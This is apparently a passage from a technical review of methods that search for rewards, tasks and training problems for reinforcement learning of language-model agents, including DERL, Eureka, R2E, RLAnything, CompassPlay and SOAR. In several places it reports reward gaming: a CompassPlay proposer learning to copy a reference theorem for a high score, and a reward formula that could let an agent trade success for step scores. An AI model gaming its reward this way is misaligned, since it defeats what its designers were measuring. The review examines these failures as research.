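DERL has two training schemes. In DERL-base, every inner run starts from the original model. In DERL-full, each round after the first starts from the best agent of the previous round, so the reward can change as the agent improves. In Rajendran and colleagues' practice experiments, the best reward changed once the agent had learned to make a delivery, which suggests why changing the reward could help.

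After the search, Cheng and colleagues discard the agents and keep the rewards. They then train a new agent on all the training tasks, for no longer than the agents it is compared with. DERL-base trains it with the one selected formula, and DERL-full replays the formulas from each round in their original order. They run the final test only on the new agent, which is sensible because an agent taken straight from the search might have scored well through luck.

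### Results on long tasks

Cheng and colleagues tested DERL on two text games, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the agent. In ALFWorld, the agent moves around a simulated house and follows instructions such as putting a watch in a safe. ScienceWorld is a similar game with science tasks. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over four training runs. "Outcome reward" means training on g₁ alone.

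| Test tasks | Outcome reward | Plain average of the primitives | DERL-base | DERL-full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 76.6 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, new objects and instructions | 71.1 | 85.4 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| ALFWorld, new types of task | 29.7 | 30.5 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 21.1 | 37.9 | 47.7 | 98.2 |
| ScienceWorld, new variants | 13.7 | 31.3 | 43.0 | 95.3 |
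| ScienceWorld, new types of task | 10.9 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.3 |

On the first two rows, most of the gain comes from using step scores at all, and the confidence intervals of DERL-base and the plain average overlap. The formula matters much more on new types of ALFWorld task. There the plain average barely improves on the outcome reward, while RLVMR, the best hand-designed reward, reaches 56.3%. DERL-base beats RLVMR by about 9 percentage points, and DERL-full beats it by about 20.

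One possible reason is that the plain average gives too little weight to success. If step scores lie between 0 and 1, a failed attempt with perfect step scores earns 0.75, while a successful attempt with step scores of zero earns 0.25. With the learned formula above, a successful attempt earns at least 0.67 and a failed one at most 0.5.

Even so, ranking every success above every failure isn't enough to make a reward safe. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition under which maximising rewards on intermediate steps leads to the best outcomes: an action that is worse for the outcome must never have, or tie for, the highest expected total reward. In the learned formula, step scores can raise the reward by up to 0.5 or lower it by up to 0.33. An agent could therefore gain as much reward on average from better step scores as from an 83-percentage-point rise in its success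 rate. DERL has some protection against this because its outer loop scores each formula by success alone, so a formula that taught agents to sacrifice success for step scores would probably lose to the others.

On ScienceWorld, DERL-full roughly doubles the success rate of DERL-base on familiar tasks and new variants, but beats it by only one point on new types of task. In the first third of training, the DERL-full agent did no better than an agent trained on the plain average, and it pulled ahead only after the reward changed. Part of the gain may therefore come from changing the reward partway through, whatever the new reward is. Training an agent on three arbitrary formulas in sequence would help test this.

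### Mathematics, and what the search adds

The gains are small in mathematics. The four primitives check whether the final answer is correct, whether it is in the required box, whether the response contains markers such as "Step 1", and whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 59.1% with the outcome reward, 60.5% with DERL-base and 60.9% with DERL-full.

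DERL at least did not lower accuracy. Adding format rewards by hand, or averaging the primitives, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by up to 3.9 points but lowered it on MATH by up to 4.2 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these rewards improved the model's formatting but weakened its reasoning.

They also used GSM8K to check whether training the proposer was worth the trouble. One alternative sampled formulas at random from the untrained proposer. Another replaced the proposer with GPT-4o, which received the previous round's formulas and scores in its prompt but no training. All three searches trained 1.5-billion-parameter agents and had the same number of inner runs. The final agents scored:

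| Source of the reward | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward, no search | 75.8% |
| Random search | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o as a fixed proposer | 77.2% |
| DERL-base | 79.2% |

Over seven rounds, the average accuracy of agents trained on DERL's proposals rose from 75.1% to 78.3%, while the average for agents trained on GPT-4o's proposals stayed between 76% and 77%, so the trained proposer did learn something. But its lead over GPT-4o was only about 27 of the 1,319 test questions, and GPT-4o is an old model. A current model might well write better formulas without any training.

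In one ALFWorld search, the proposer mostly learned to stop writing broken formulas, such as ones that had unbalanced brackets or penalised success. The average score rose from 0.44 for its first eight formulas to 0.87 for the eight in the fourth round, while the best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898. Three of the first eight scored 0 and one scored 0.02, but all eight in the fourth round scored above 0.82.

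A single training run is also too noisy to rank the formulas that work. The proposer wrote g₁ + g₂(g₃/2) − g₄/3 twice, and the formula scored 0.859 in the second round and 0.898 in the fourth. That difference is about half the range between the best and worst formulas in the fourth round. The scores are therefore weak evidence for the details of this formula, such as its odd penalty for good steps near the end.

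Neither the comparison with random search nor the validation scores show whether the best of the first eight formulas would have done just as well on ALFWorld. Cheng and colleagues ran the comparison only on GSM8K. The validation scores come from familiar types of task, and two formulas with the same score there might differ on new ones.

GRPO may explain why so many formulas work about equally well. One of the first eight formulas scored 0.85 even though it gave g₂ a weight of only 0.01 and the other step scores even less. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, two with g₂ = 1 and two with g₂ = 0, and their other step scores are equal. Their rewards differ by only 0.01, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.005. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, as they would be with a weight of 1. If some attempts succeed, g₁ dominates and the small term hardly matters.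 With almost any formula that gives success the most weight, the step scores will therefore distinguish attempts that have the same outcome.

### What the search costs

DERL-base ran for 5 to 16 rounds, which required 40 to 128 inner runs plus the final one. On GSM8K, four formulas per round worked as well as eight and cut the search to 28 runs.

DERL-full uses less compute than DERL-base because it divides the length of one ordinary training run among its rounds. On ALFWorld, it used 80 short runs, equal in compute to eight full-length ones. A nine-round DERL-base search on the same game uses 72 longer runs, equal to about 29 full-length ones. DERL-full also did better on new types of task.

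Renting the compute for one R1-Zero run would cost $202,000, so eight full-length runs would cost about $1.6 million. That is a lot for a university, but it is a hundredth of the $160 million that a search on the scale of the CartPole experiments would cost. Money is therefore no longer a decisive objection to premise 3. However, we still lack evidence from larger agents, since none in these experiments had more than 3 billion parameters.

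### Training on success directly

DERL measures success with a program that checks whether the agent completed the task or gave the right answer. A designer who has this program can use it as the reward and skip the outer loop, which is ordinary training on a verifier. Sorg's argument implies that a good enough agent would gain nothing from any other reward.

The mathematics results fit this objection. A search with dozens of inner runs raised the MATH score by less than two points. The comparison also favours DERL, because the outcome-reward agent received the computation of only one run. Cheng and colleagues gave DERL and the other proposers equal computation, but that doesn't show whether searching is worthwhile at all. The extra computation could have been used for longer training on the outcome reward, more attempts per problem or a larger model. Until someone compares DERL with these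 alternatives, there is little reason to use it for problems that the model often solves.

The case for learned rewards is stronger on tasks where success is rare. Li, Tan and Wang (2026) state in *Beyond Scripted Search* that, for robots and similar control systems, a task's own success rate is too sparse to drive learning. Experiments by Jaswal and colleagues support this. Agents trained on raw simulator observations and rewarded only for success failed on four of five tasks. But those agents all started from random behaviour, whereas a pretrained language model usually succeeds on some attempts.

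Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that a pretrained model made no progress on extremely hard mathematics problems when trained with outcome rewards, but improved when rewarded for each segment on the way to a solution. Their method builds the reward from one reference solution per problem and has no outer loop. The result therefore supports giving models more frequent rewards, but not searching for those rewards.

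The same distinction applies to ALFWorld, where RLVMR's hand-designed reward already gains 27 points over the outcome reward on new types of task. The outer loop adds 9 more points with DERL-base or 20 with DERL-full. Those are large gains, but the fair comparison for a learned reward is with the best reward a person could write in the same time, which is usually a stronger baseline than a reward for success alone.

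Length may matter as much as rarity. An ALFWorld agent faces the same problem as the chess program, because it learns whether it succeeded only after many actions. In the mathematics experiments, the whole response is a single action. Sorg and colleagues' work on limited agents would predict the large gains in the games and the small ones in mathematics. However, the games were also harder for the model, so these results can't separate the effects of length and difficulty. With the outcome reward, the model solved 59% of the MATH problems but only 11% to 30% of the new types of game task.

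A third reply is that designers want an agent to succeed on tasks it hasn't trained on, which an outer loop can measure and direct training doesn't. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains control agents in one set of environments and chooses the reward whose agent does best in another. An agent trained directly on the second set would probably do better there, but the designer would have no new environments left to test it on.

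This argument is good in principle, but the ALFWorld results support it less strongly than they seem to. DERL's validation tasks were a random fifth of the training tasks, so the search never scored a formula on a new type of task. The big improvement on new types was therefore a side effect that nobody has properly explained. Scoring dozens of agents on the same validation tasks also risks overfitting to them.

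### Rewards written as code

DERL learns only how to combine checks that people have written. People decided, for example, that attempts should have three phases and that actions should match their labels. The outcome reward and the plain average are both formulas that the proposer could have written. The checks don't have to be perfect. On GSM8K, removing any one check except the correctness check lowered the score by at most 1.3 points. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of the formatting check, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight.

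Language models can also write reward functions, and robotics researchers have used them this way since 2023. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and Eureka trained an agent on each. The prompt for the next round contained the best function and a record of how each of its terms and the success measure had changed during training. Eureka ran five rounds and repeated the whole search five times, so each task took 400 training runs.

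Eureka's rewards beat those of the benchmarks' designers on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. This was a strong result because the training settings already suited the designers' rewards. Some of Eureka's best rewards correlated negatively with the designers' rewards. With a curriculum, Eureka also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen.

When Ma and colleagues withheld the record of individual terms and gave GPT-4 only the success scores, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. A success score can show that a reward is bad but not what to change, and it is the only feedback DERL's proposer gets.

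In another experiment, people described in words what they disliked about a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. Most of the 20 people in a follow-up study preferred the resulting runner, even though it was slower than the one from the ordinary search, so the success measure hadn't captured everything they cared about.

#### Better use of failed candidates

Eureka keeps only the best candidate from each round, which wastes most of the information from the training runs. Later systems try to use more of it. For example, *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidates in a search tree. In Chang, Liu and colleagues' *R2E* (2026), one language model writes rewards under three sets of instructions. As the Explorer, it looks for new kinds of reward; as the Guardian, it carefully adjusts the best one; and as the Evolver, it combines two good ones. A shared pool holds the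 five best rewards from all rounds. The search explores more at the start and refines more at the end.

With 80 training runs per task, R2E averaged 2.49 over six robot tasks and Eureka averaged 1.46, on a scale where training on the task signal alone scores 0 and training on the human reward scores 1. One task, opening a cabinet door, inflates these averages. Policies trained on the human reward rarely opened the door (0.12 on a scale of 0 to 1), while those trained on R2E's reward always did, which counts as a score of about 8. Without that task, the averages are 1.36 for R2E and 1.13 for Eureka.

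Searching more candidates gave better rewards. On a task with a pen, agents succeeded 39% of the time after a search with 16 candidates, 65% with 48, 90% with 80 and 92% with 112. Each candidate takes much more compute for a language model, so most researchers may only be able to run the smaller searches.

Li and colleagues found that 77% of the 684 candidate rewards in a tree search on seven robot-hand tasks neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Their system, ARBO, stores every candidate in files with its training curves and error messages, and a language-model agent decides which files to read before it writes the next batch. The agent can't run the evaluation itself or alter the recorded scores. On ten manipulation tasks, ARBO's average success rate was 29.9% higher than the mean of the rival methods for the same number of training runs.

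#### Learning what the agent observes

A good reward can't help an agent that lacks the information it needs. LIMEN, a system by Jaswal and colleagues, searches for observations as well as rewards. In a grid world where the agent has to place one object next to another, searching for a reward alone gave 19% success, while searching for both gave 99%. On a harder version with several rooms, the figures were 1% and 85%. Searching for a reward alone did poorly because the standard observations didn't describe how objects related to each other.

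The opposite was true for a robot arm that follows a moving target. Searching only for observations gave 0%, while searching only for a reward gave 70%. Searching for both gave 45%, possibly because it produced needlessly complicated observations. The 45% came from ten fresh training runs. During the search, the same design had scored 67% over three runs of the same length. The highest of 30 noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, which is another reason to retrain after a search, as Cheng and colleagues did.

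LIMEN also gives clearer evidence than DERL that feedback improves the candidates. Jaswal and colleagues had the language model write 30 designs independently for each of four tasks, without showing it any results. On every task, the best of these designs performed far worse than the best design from the search with feedback. Each search took one to seven GPU hours and cost $3 to $11 in language-model fees.

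A language-model agent's equivalent of an observation is whatever its software puts in the prompt, such as the results of earlier commands. DERL does not change what the software includes. If an agent fails because its prompt omits something it needs, a learned reward will probably help no more than it did in the grid world.

#### Searching without a given success measure

Eureka, R2E, ARBO and LIMEN all depend on a success measure that somebody supplies. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tried to remove this requirement. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the machine and its goal. A language model proposes a way to measure performance and turns it into code. It does this three times, and LEARN-Opt uses a vote among the three programs to decide which reward produced the best agent.

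Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten complete LEARN-Opt searches on each of five control tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano, and did the same with Eureka. They then trained new agents on the final rewards with different random seeds. On all five tasks, the final rewards from both systems were worse on average than the original hand-written reward, but the best LEARN-Opt reward beat the original on most of the tasks. For a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained on the original reward reached a speed of 7.0, compared with an average of 5.3 for the LEARN-Opt rewards and 8.1 for the best of the ten.

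A designer needs about ten searches to find a good reward, and then has to identify it among the results. Cardenoso and Caarls did so using success measures they had defined themselves. LEARN-Opt can search without a human-defined measure, but its best results depend on using one for the final selection. When they also supplied their measures during the search, the average for the four-legged robot rose to 7.0, level with the original reward.

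With the measures supplied, their agents for the four-legged robot also did worse on new random seeds, averaging 8.1 on the seed used in the search and 7.0 on four others. A designer who wants one good agent can keep the one from the search and ignore the difference. DERL discards the agent from its search in the final step, so it needs rewards that also work in a new training run.

### Code rewards for a language model

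*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) applied Eureka's approach to training a language model. In each of five rounds, the language model Kimi K2 wrote ten reward functions for school word problems. Each function was added to three fixed rewards for formatting and correctness, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the total for 500 GRPO steps. Kimi K2 received the ranked results before writing the next ten. The search took about 40 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

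With the fixed rewards alone, the model had an F1 score of 0.609 (F1 combines precision and recall). The best single addition raised this to 0.787, and the best combination raised it to 0.795, with 66.0% of answers correct. The average candidate in the first round scored 0.596, slightly worse than the fixed rewards alone, but by the fifth round the average had risen to 0.632.

Five rewards drawn at random gave an F1 of only 0.047, which shows that adding rewards indiscriminately can ruin a model's performance. Ahmadi and colleagues take this as proof that the ranked feedback drives the gain. But comparing the best rewards with random ones tests the value of selection, which would help even if Kimi K2 had received no scores. To test the feedback, they would have had to pick the best of 50 rewards written without it, as Jaswal and colleagues did with their independent designs.

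The search ranked all 50 rewards on the GSM8K test set, and the reported results come from the same questions, so the winning scores are probably too high. Retraining the best combination three times gave an average score of 0.785, which rules out a lucky training run as the explanation, but the reward may still happen to suit those questions.

The baseline also wasn't trained on success alone. Its three rewards awarded up to 5 points for formatting and 3 for a correct answer, with partial credit for near misses. The search may have made up for a poor starting reward, and the experiment can't show that the search's result beats a plain reward for correct answers. DERL's experiments include that comparison and keep the test set out of the search, which makes its smaller gains in mathematics more believable than these larger ones.

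*EvoRS* (2026) extends the search beyond mathematics to writing and roleplay, using a coding agent to revise the rewards while the model trains. These tasks have no success rate for an outer loop to maximise, so *EvoRS* chooses between revisions by comparing how the rewards behave.

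## Learned tasks and environments for language-model agents

DERL learns a reward but does not change the tasks. Ferreira's framework also covers learning the environment, and in CartPole a neural network replaced the physics. A language-model agent's environment has more parts, so learning it can mean rewriting existing tasks, generating new tasks together with a way to check the answers, or simulating the result of each action, such as the page that loads after a click.

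A generator of tasks or responses needs its own training signal. Most systems use difficulty, measured by how often the agent succeeds. A more informative signal compares gradients. It is high when training on a task would move the agent's parameters in the same direction as training on the target problems. The outer loop can also train the agent on the new tasks and measure how much it improves on real ones. Only this measured improvement fully addresses the two-level problem, because the other signals predict the effect of training without checking it.

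### Difficulty as a training signal

GRPO can learn from a task only if some attempts receive higher rewards than others. With eight attempts per task, a model that succeeds half the time almost always produces a mix of successes and failures. A model that succeeds 95% of the time produces a mix on about a third of tasks, and one that succeeds 1% of the time does so on about one in thirteen. Tasks of medium difficulty therefore waste the least computation.

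Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues, trains one language model both to write coding tasks and to solve them. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input. Running the program gives the correct output, so every task comes with a verifier. As solver, the model must predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The proposer receives a higher reward for tasks that the model rarely solves, as long as it solves them sometimes.

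Later systems aim at different success rates. *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) evolves a collection of school word problems and keeps the ones with the most even mix of successes and failures. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) rewards the proposer if exactly one of eight attempts succeeds. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) shows the proposer a very hard problem and rewards it for writing an easier version, then a harder version of the easier one.

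| System | Score for a task with success rate p | Highest at |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, if 0 < p < 1 | The lowest rate above zero |
| DéjàQ | p(1 − p) | 50% |
| GASP, easier version | [4p(1 − p)]⁵, if p is 30–70% | 50% |
| GASP, harder version | 10p[(1 − p)/0.9]⁹, if p is 10–50% | 10% |
| ANCORA | 1 if one attempt in eight succeeds, otherwise 0 | 12.5% on average |

A task can have the ideal success rate and still be useless or broken. In one of DéjàQ's generated problems, a fog bank crosses a 72-mile city at a speed that starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and "decreases uniformly" to half of that. The stored answer is 384 minutes, which is correct if the speed falls steadily over time. If it falls steadily over distance, the answer is about 399 minutes. If half the attempts used each reading, the success rate would be 50% and the problem would get the highest possible score.

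Röpke and colleagues measured how often problems were invalid, using GPT-5 mini as the judge. Before training, problems with higher scores were less likely to be invalid, so the score worked as a filter. After training, they were more likely to be invalid. Röpke and colleagues suggest that a stronger student makes new, correct problems of middling difficulty harder to find, so invalid ones can make up a larger share. Their training improves only the student's answers and never rewards the model for writing better problems.

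DéjàQ's results suggest that its gains came more from creating new problems than from choosing problems by difficulty. On a test set of slightly harder word problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 77.4% before training and 83.7% after training with all of DéjàQ's ways of rewriting problems. A control run that used the same scoring but could choose only from the original problem templates reached 64.2%, far below the untrained model. On MATH-500, which has a wider range of competition problems, DéjàQ's gain was 1.6 points, well within the margin of error.

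GASP is designed to generate training problems that are relevant as well as difficult. Jana and colleagues collected 146 programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had never solved in 100 attempts, either during several ordinary training runs or after training with Absolute Zero. For example, given a problem about moving through a grid of magnets, the proposer wrote an easier one about finding the largest open area in a maze. The model trained with GASP solved 33.7% of new problems at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero and 33.1% for ordinary training on real problems.

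Across three runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 hard problems at some point, though it often solved a problem at one checkpoint and failed it at the next. The baselines necessarily solved none, because Jana and colleagues had removed every problem that a baseline could solve. New runs of the baselines might solve a few by luck.

### Rewriting tasks during training

In February 2026 Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, combined task rewriting with a reward model that keeps learning. The agent attempts each task eight times. A reward model, itself a language model, judges every step three times and gives +1 for progress or −1 for an error or no progress. The reward for step i is

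Rᵢ = O + (λ/m) · Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ

where O is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed, Sᵢⱼ is the j-th judgment, m is the number of judgments and λ is 1 by default. If two of three judgments approve a step, the reward is 1.33 in a successful attempt and −0.67 in a failed one. The agent's update compares these rewards across attempts at the same step number.

The reward model learns from the same quantity. Each of its judgments receives a reward of Rᵢ · Sᵢⱼ, so in the successful attempt the approving judgments receive 1.33 and the dissenting one receives −1.33. In the failed attempt, the dissenting judgment receives 0.67 and the others receive −0.67. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this consistency feedback. With λ = 1, Rᵢ never has the opposite sign to O, so the final outcome determines which judgments count as right. Judgments that approve a useful action are therefore penalised if the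 attempt later fails, although over many attempts useful actions should appear more often in successes.

The update compares the three judgments of a step with each other, so the reward model learns nothing from a step on which all three agree, even if all three are wrong.

The rule for tasks depends on the share of attempts that succeed:

- If it is above 80%, a small language model rewrites the task to make it harder. The new version replaces the old one only if the agent solves it less often than before but still more than 20% of the time.
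- If it is below 20%, the language model makes the task easier. The new version has to raise the success rate but keep it below 80%.

The language model receives a summary of the errors that the reward model found. When the agent always failed a computer task, the language model added tips about two specific mistakes. When the agent always succeeded in a text game but spent most of its steps searching, the language model replaced the target object with a rarer one. A much stronger model solved 94% to 97% of the accepted tasks at least once in 16 attempts, so few of them were impossible.

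The main tests used ALFWorld (the household text game from DERL's experiments) and OSWorld (a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software). The table gives success rates in percent.

| What learns or changes | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | OSWorld, familiar | OSWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 39.0 | 44.9 | 40.4 | 16.1 |
| Agent | 51.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 19.8 |
| Agent and reward model | 55.6 | 61.8 | 49.6 | 20.0 |
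| Agent, reward model and tasks | 60.2 | 63.6 | 52.1 | 21.3 |

Every addition helped, but most of the improvement comes from training the agent with a fixed reward model and fixed tasks. Rewriting tasks added 4.6 points on familiar ALFWorld tasks and 1.8 points on new ones, and the smaller gain amounts to two or three of the 134 test tasks. The rise from 40.4% to 52.1% on 230 familiar OSWorld tasks is also less impressive than it looks, because the agent appears to have trained on those same tasks. On other kinds of OSWorld task, task rewriting contributed 1.3 of the 5.2 points that the whole system gained.

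RLAnything trains its parts jointly, but it isn't strictly a two-level method because it never checks whether training on a rewritten task makes the agent better at other tasks. The reward model improves at predicting outcomes, but the task rewriter doesn't learn. A rewritten task that the agent solves half the time replaces the original even if the agent learns nothing useful from it.

*AutoScaffold* (November 2026) changes prompts in a similar way. A fixed teacher model examines the training run and adds hints to the student's training prompts. The student is later tested without hints. The paper reports a gain of 7.2 points on ALFWorld over ordinary reinforcement learning. It also shows mathematically that a hint can be too strong. If a hint makes every attempt succeed, GRPO again has no difference in reward to learn from. Besides a success rate, the teacher can use training statistics,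 individual attempts and its own past decisions, but it isn't trained on the student's progress.

### Agreement with a reference gradient

*CompassPlay* (2026), published in September, replaces Absolute Zero's difficulty reward with an estimate of how much a task would help. The designer supplies a few reference problems with correct solutions. Let L_ref be the solver's average loss on those solutions, which is low when the solver gives them a high probability, and let g be the gradient of its loss on a verified solution to the proposed task. If the solver took one small step of size η on that task, the reference loss would fall by

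L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η · (g · g_ref)

where g_ref is the gradient of L_ref. The inner product g · g_ref is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when training on the task would make the reference loss worse.

This is a one-step meta-gradient with tasks in place of reward parameters. Suppose the next update trains on a mixture of tasks and gives task x the weight wₓ:

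θ′ = θ − η · Σₓ wₓgₓ

dL_ref/dwₓ = −η · (gₓ · g_ref)

The second line applies the chain rule from Zheng and colleagues' method for learned rewards. Strictly, g_ref should be computed at the updated parameters θ′, but for a small step the current parameters give nearly the same result. The proposer then learns by policy gradient to write tasks with high scores.

CompassPlay also divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. In an example with two parameters, let g_ref = (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6. A task with gradient (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 and a cosine of 1. A third task, with gradient (0, 2), scores 0 on both. All three could have the same success rate, in which case a difficulty reward would score them equally.

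The first task would reduce the reference loss most according to the first-order formula, but the cosine is higher for the second because none of its effect goes in other directions. In single runs, using the cosine instead of the inner product improved final results by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics. Another ablation used gradients of the solver's actual reinforcement learning objective instead of its loss on written solutions. This is closer to a true meta-gradient, but it used 1.7 times the computation and gave worse results, possibly because of sampling noise in those gradients.

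Written solutions also provide a signal when the model never solves a target problem, because the model still has a gradient on a correct solution. However, the designer must have that solution, and the solver must sometimes succeed at the proposed tasks.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model trained on coding tasks it wrote itself, with 32 competition mathematics problems as the reference. The figures are average accuracies in percent over several benchmarks.

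| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only the solver's objective) | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

CompassPlay's lead over the difficulty reward on coding is clear across three runs of each method. Its lead in mathematics is larger, but the runs varied so much that it could be chance. This uncertainty is awkward because the reference problems directed training towards mathematics. CompassPlay also uses more compute. When both methods had about 69 GPU-hours, its lead shrank to 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics, and at 60 GPU-hours they were level.

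A second experiment, in the theorem-proving language Lean, exposed a weakness in the signal. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a related one. The reference was the proof of the original theorem. A copy has almost the same gradient as the original, so the proposer learned to copy. At one point, 96% of its eligible proposals were close copies. With the difficulty reward, copying soon fell below 1%.

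Copying fell to below 0.5% when the cosine was multiplied by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original. The corrected version needed 40% fewer GPU-hours than the difficulty reward to reach the same number of proved theorems. By the end of the experiment, training with the corrected version had produced proofs of 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, in one run of each. In the coding experiment, the proposer was not given the reference problems, so it couldn't copy them.

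### Teachers rewarded by a student's progress

The full two-level problem appears in Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. Their system, SOAR, has two copies of the same language model, a teacher that writes problems with answers and a student that trains on them. The teacher's objective is

maximise over φ: E[ R(θ′(X); D) ]

subject to θ′(X) = RL-update(θ, X)

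Here φ is the teacher's parameters, X is a set of problems the teacher writes, and θ′(X) is the student's parameters after reinforcement learning on X. R is the trained student's performance on D, a collection of real problems. This optimisation problem has the same form as the one Ferreira and colleagues solved for CartPole.

Answering a mathematics question is a one-step episode, so a teacher that writes both the question and the answer produces a synthetic environment, much like the one-step environments that Liesen and colleagues evolved.

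Sundaram and colleagues chose mathematics problems that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Half served for training and half for testing. Each round of the outer loop goes as follows:

1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 questions with answers. It never sees the hard problems.
2. For each set, copies of the student train for 10 updates.
3. Each trained student attempts 64 of the hard training problems. The set's reward is the student's accuracy minus the accuracy of the student before training, averaged over the copies.
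4. The teacher updates by policy gradient, and the student goes back to its earlier parameters.

If the average reward over three rounds exceeds 1 percentage point, the best student becomes the new starting point, so the teacher must then help a better student. The signal is faint, since 1 percentage point of 64 problems is about two thirds of a problem.

After the search, Sundaram and colleagues trained new students on the hard problems together with the questions that had led to a new starting point. These students solved 18.9% of the hard MATH test problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 9.6% for students trained only on hard problems. Accuracy on a single attempt rose about fourfold, from 0.5%. On HARP, another set of competition problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose by 4.2 percentage points. Questions from the two searches also improved results on OlympiadBench,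 which neither search had used, by 6 and 3 points.

The teacher can learn even though the original model fails every attempt at the hard problems, because SOAR trains the student for 10 updates on easier problems before testing it on the hard ones. By then the student may solve a few of them, and those rare successes are enough to guide the teacher.

#### Measured gain compared with difficulty

Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers with a difficulty reward, keeping the other settings the same. These teachers' questions generally helped students less, although on OlympiadBench they did as well as the questions from SOAR's MATH search. One of the three difficulty-trained teachers produced questions that gave students little or no progress on any dataset. The difficulty reward also narrowed the range of questions. The effective number of distinct ideas in a set of 128 questions was 11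 for these teachers, compared with 35 for the untrained model and 32 to 35 for the teachers trained on measured gain.

A stronger language model judged that only 33% of the questions SOAR selected had a fully correct solution and that 63% made mathematical sense. One question asked for the value of x in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), which has no answer, and the teacher gave 2. The difficulty-trained teachers got 55% correct, but their students learned less. As with the CartPole environments, students can apparently learn well from inaccurate training material. Sundaram and colleagues think the variety and structure of the questions matter more than the answers, at least for a student that is stuck.

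Wrong answers may still matter, because the students also trained on real problems with correct answers, and the tests covered only problems that the model almost never solved. Training on wrong answers could do real harm to a student that already gets many right.

#### How much the search adds

The teacher had much of its teaching ability before the outer loop trained it, and the training mostly made it produce good question sets more reliably. Some students trained on the untrained teacher's questions did as well as those with a trained teacher, but their results on MATH were less consistent. On OlympiadBench, the two groups' results largely overlapped.

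On MATH, real questions worked even better than SOAR's synthetic ones, which achieved 75% of the gain from adding the official training set of 6,750 problems. Adding 128 problems drawn at random from that set worked about as well as adding all of it. A designer with a modest stock of easier problems should therefore probably use those before generating synthetic ones. On HARP, however, SOAR's 128 or 192 synthetic questions did better than 128 real HARP questions and as well as 128 real MATH questions.

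Direct training on the hard problems with four times as many attempts per problem gained only 2.8 points. This is a useful control, but the search probably used far more computation, since it ran for up to 200 rounds with several student runs in each.

*CompassPlay* includes an independent test of SOAR, with poor results. Because no public code was available, the researchers wrote their own version and ran it once for 20 rounds, which took 109 GPU-hours. Accuracy ended at 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on mathematics, below the untrained model's 46.6% and 40.5%. Each round needed 16 student runs and produced only two to four distinct reward values for 256 proposed tasks. Jana and colleagues similarly criticise rewards based on improvement as sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard.

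The failed run suggests that the method is fragile, but it doesn't refute the original result. It used a different model, started from coding tasks, departed from the published method in five ways and was much shorter than the original search. SOAR's evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model, and its inner runs of 10 updates are short enough for short-horizon bias to be a concern.

Maximising a learner's gain can also be a mistake if the test of learning is poor. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutoring models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using a fixed language model as the student and rewarding the tutor for what the student learns. Whether this reward favours teaching over giving the answer depends on how the designer measures learning. According to the paper, a tutor may also overfit to the one student it trains with, as some CartPole environments did.

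### Evidence against training the teacher

Training a teacher may not be worth the effort if a fixed one works nearly as well. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues argue in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (March 2026) that training a teacher effectively "remains elusive". They didn't test this themselves but cite the Absolute Zero paper, in which training the teacher as well brought no substantial improvement over training only the student.

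The comparison in *CompassPlay* supports the same conclusion. With no reward for the proposer, the model scored 1.9 points lower on coding and 0.3 points higher on mathematics than with the difficulty reward. The no-reward baseline is a single run, and its proposer still changed as the solver learned because the two share parameters.

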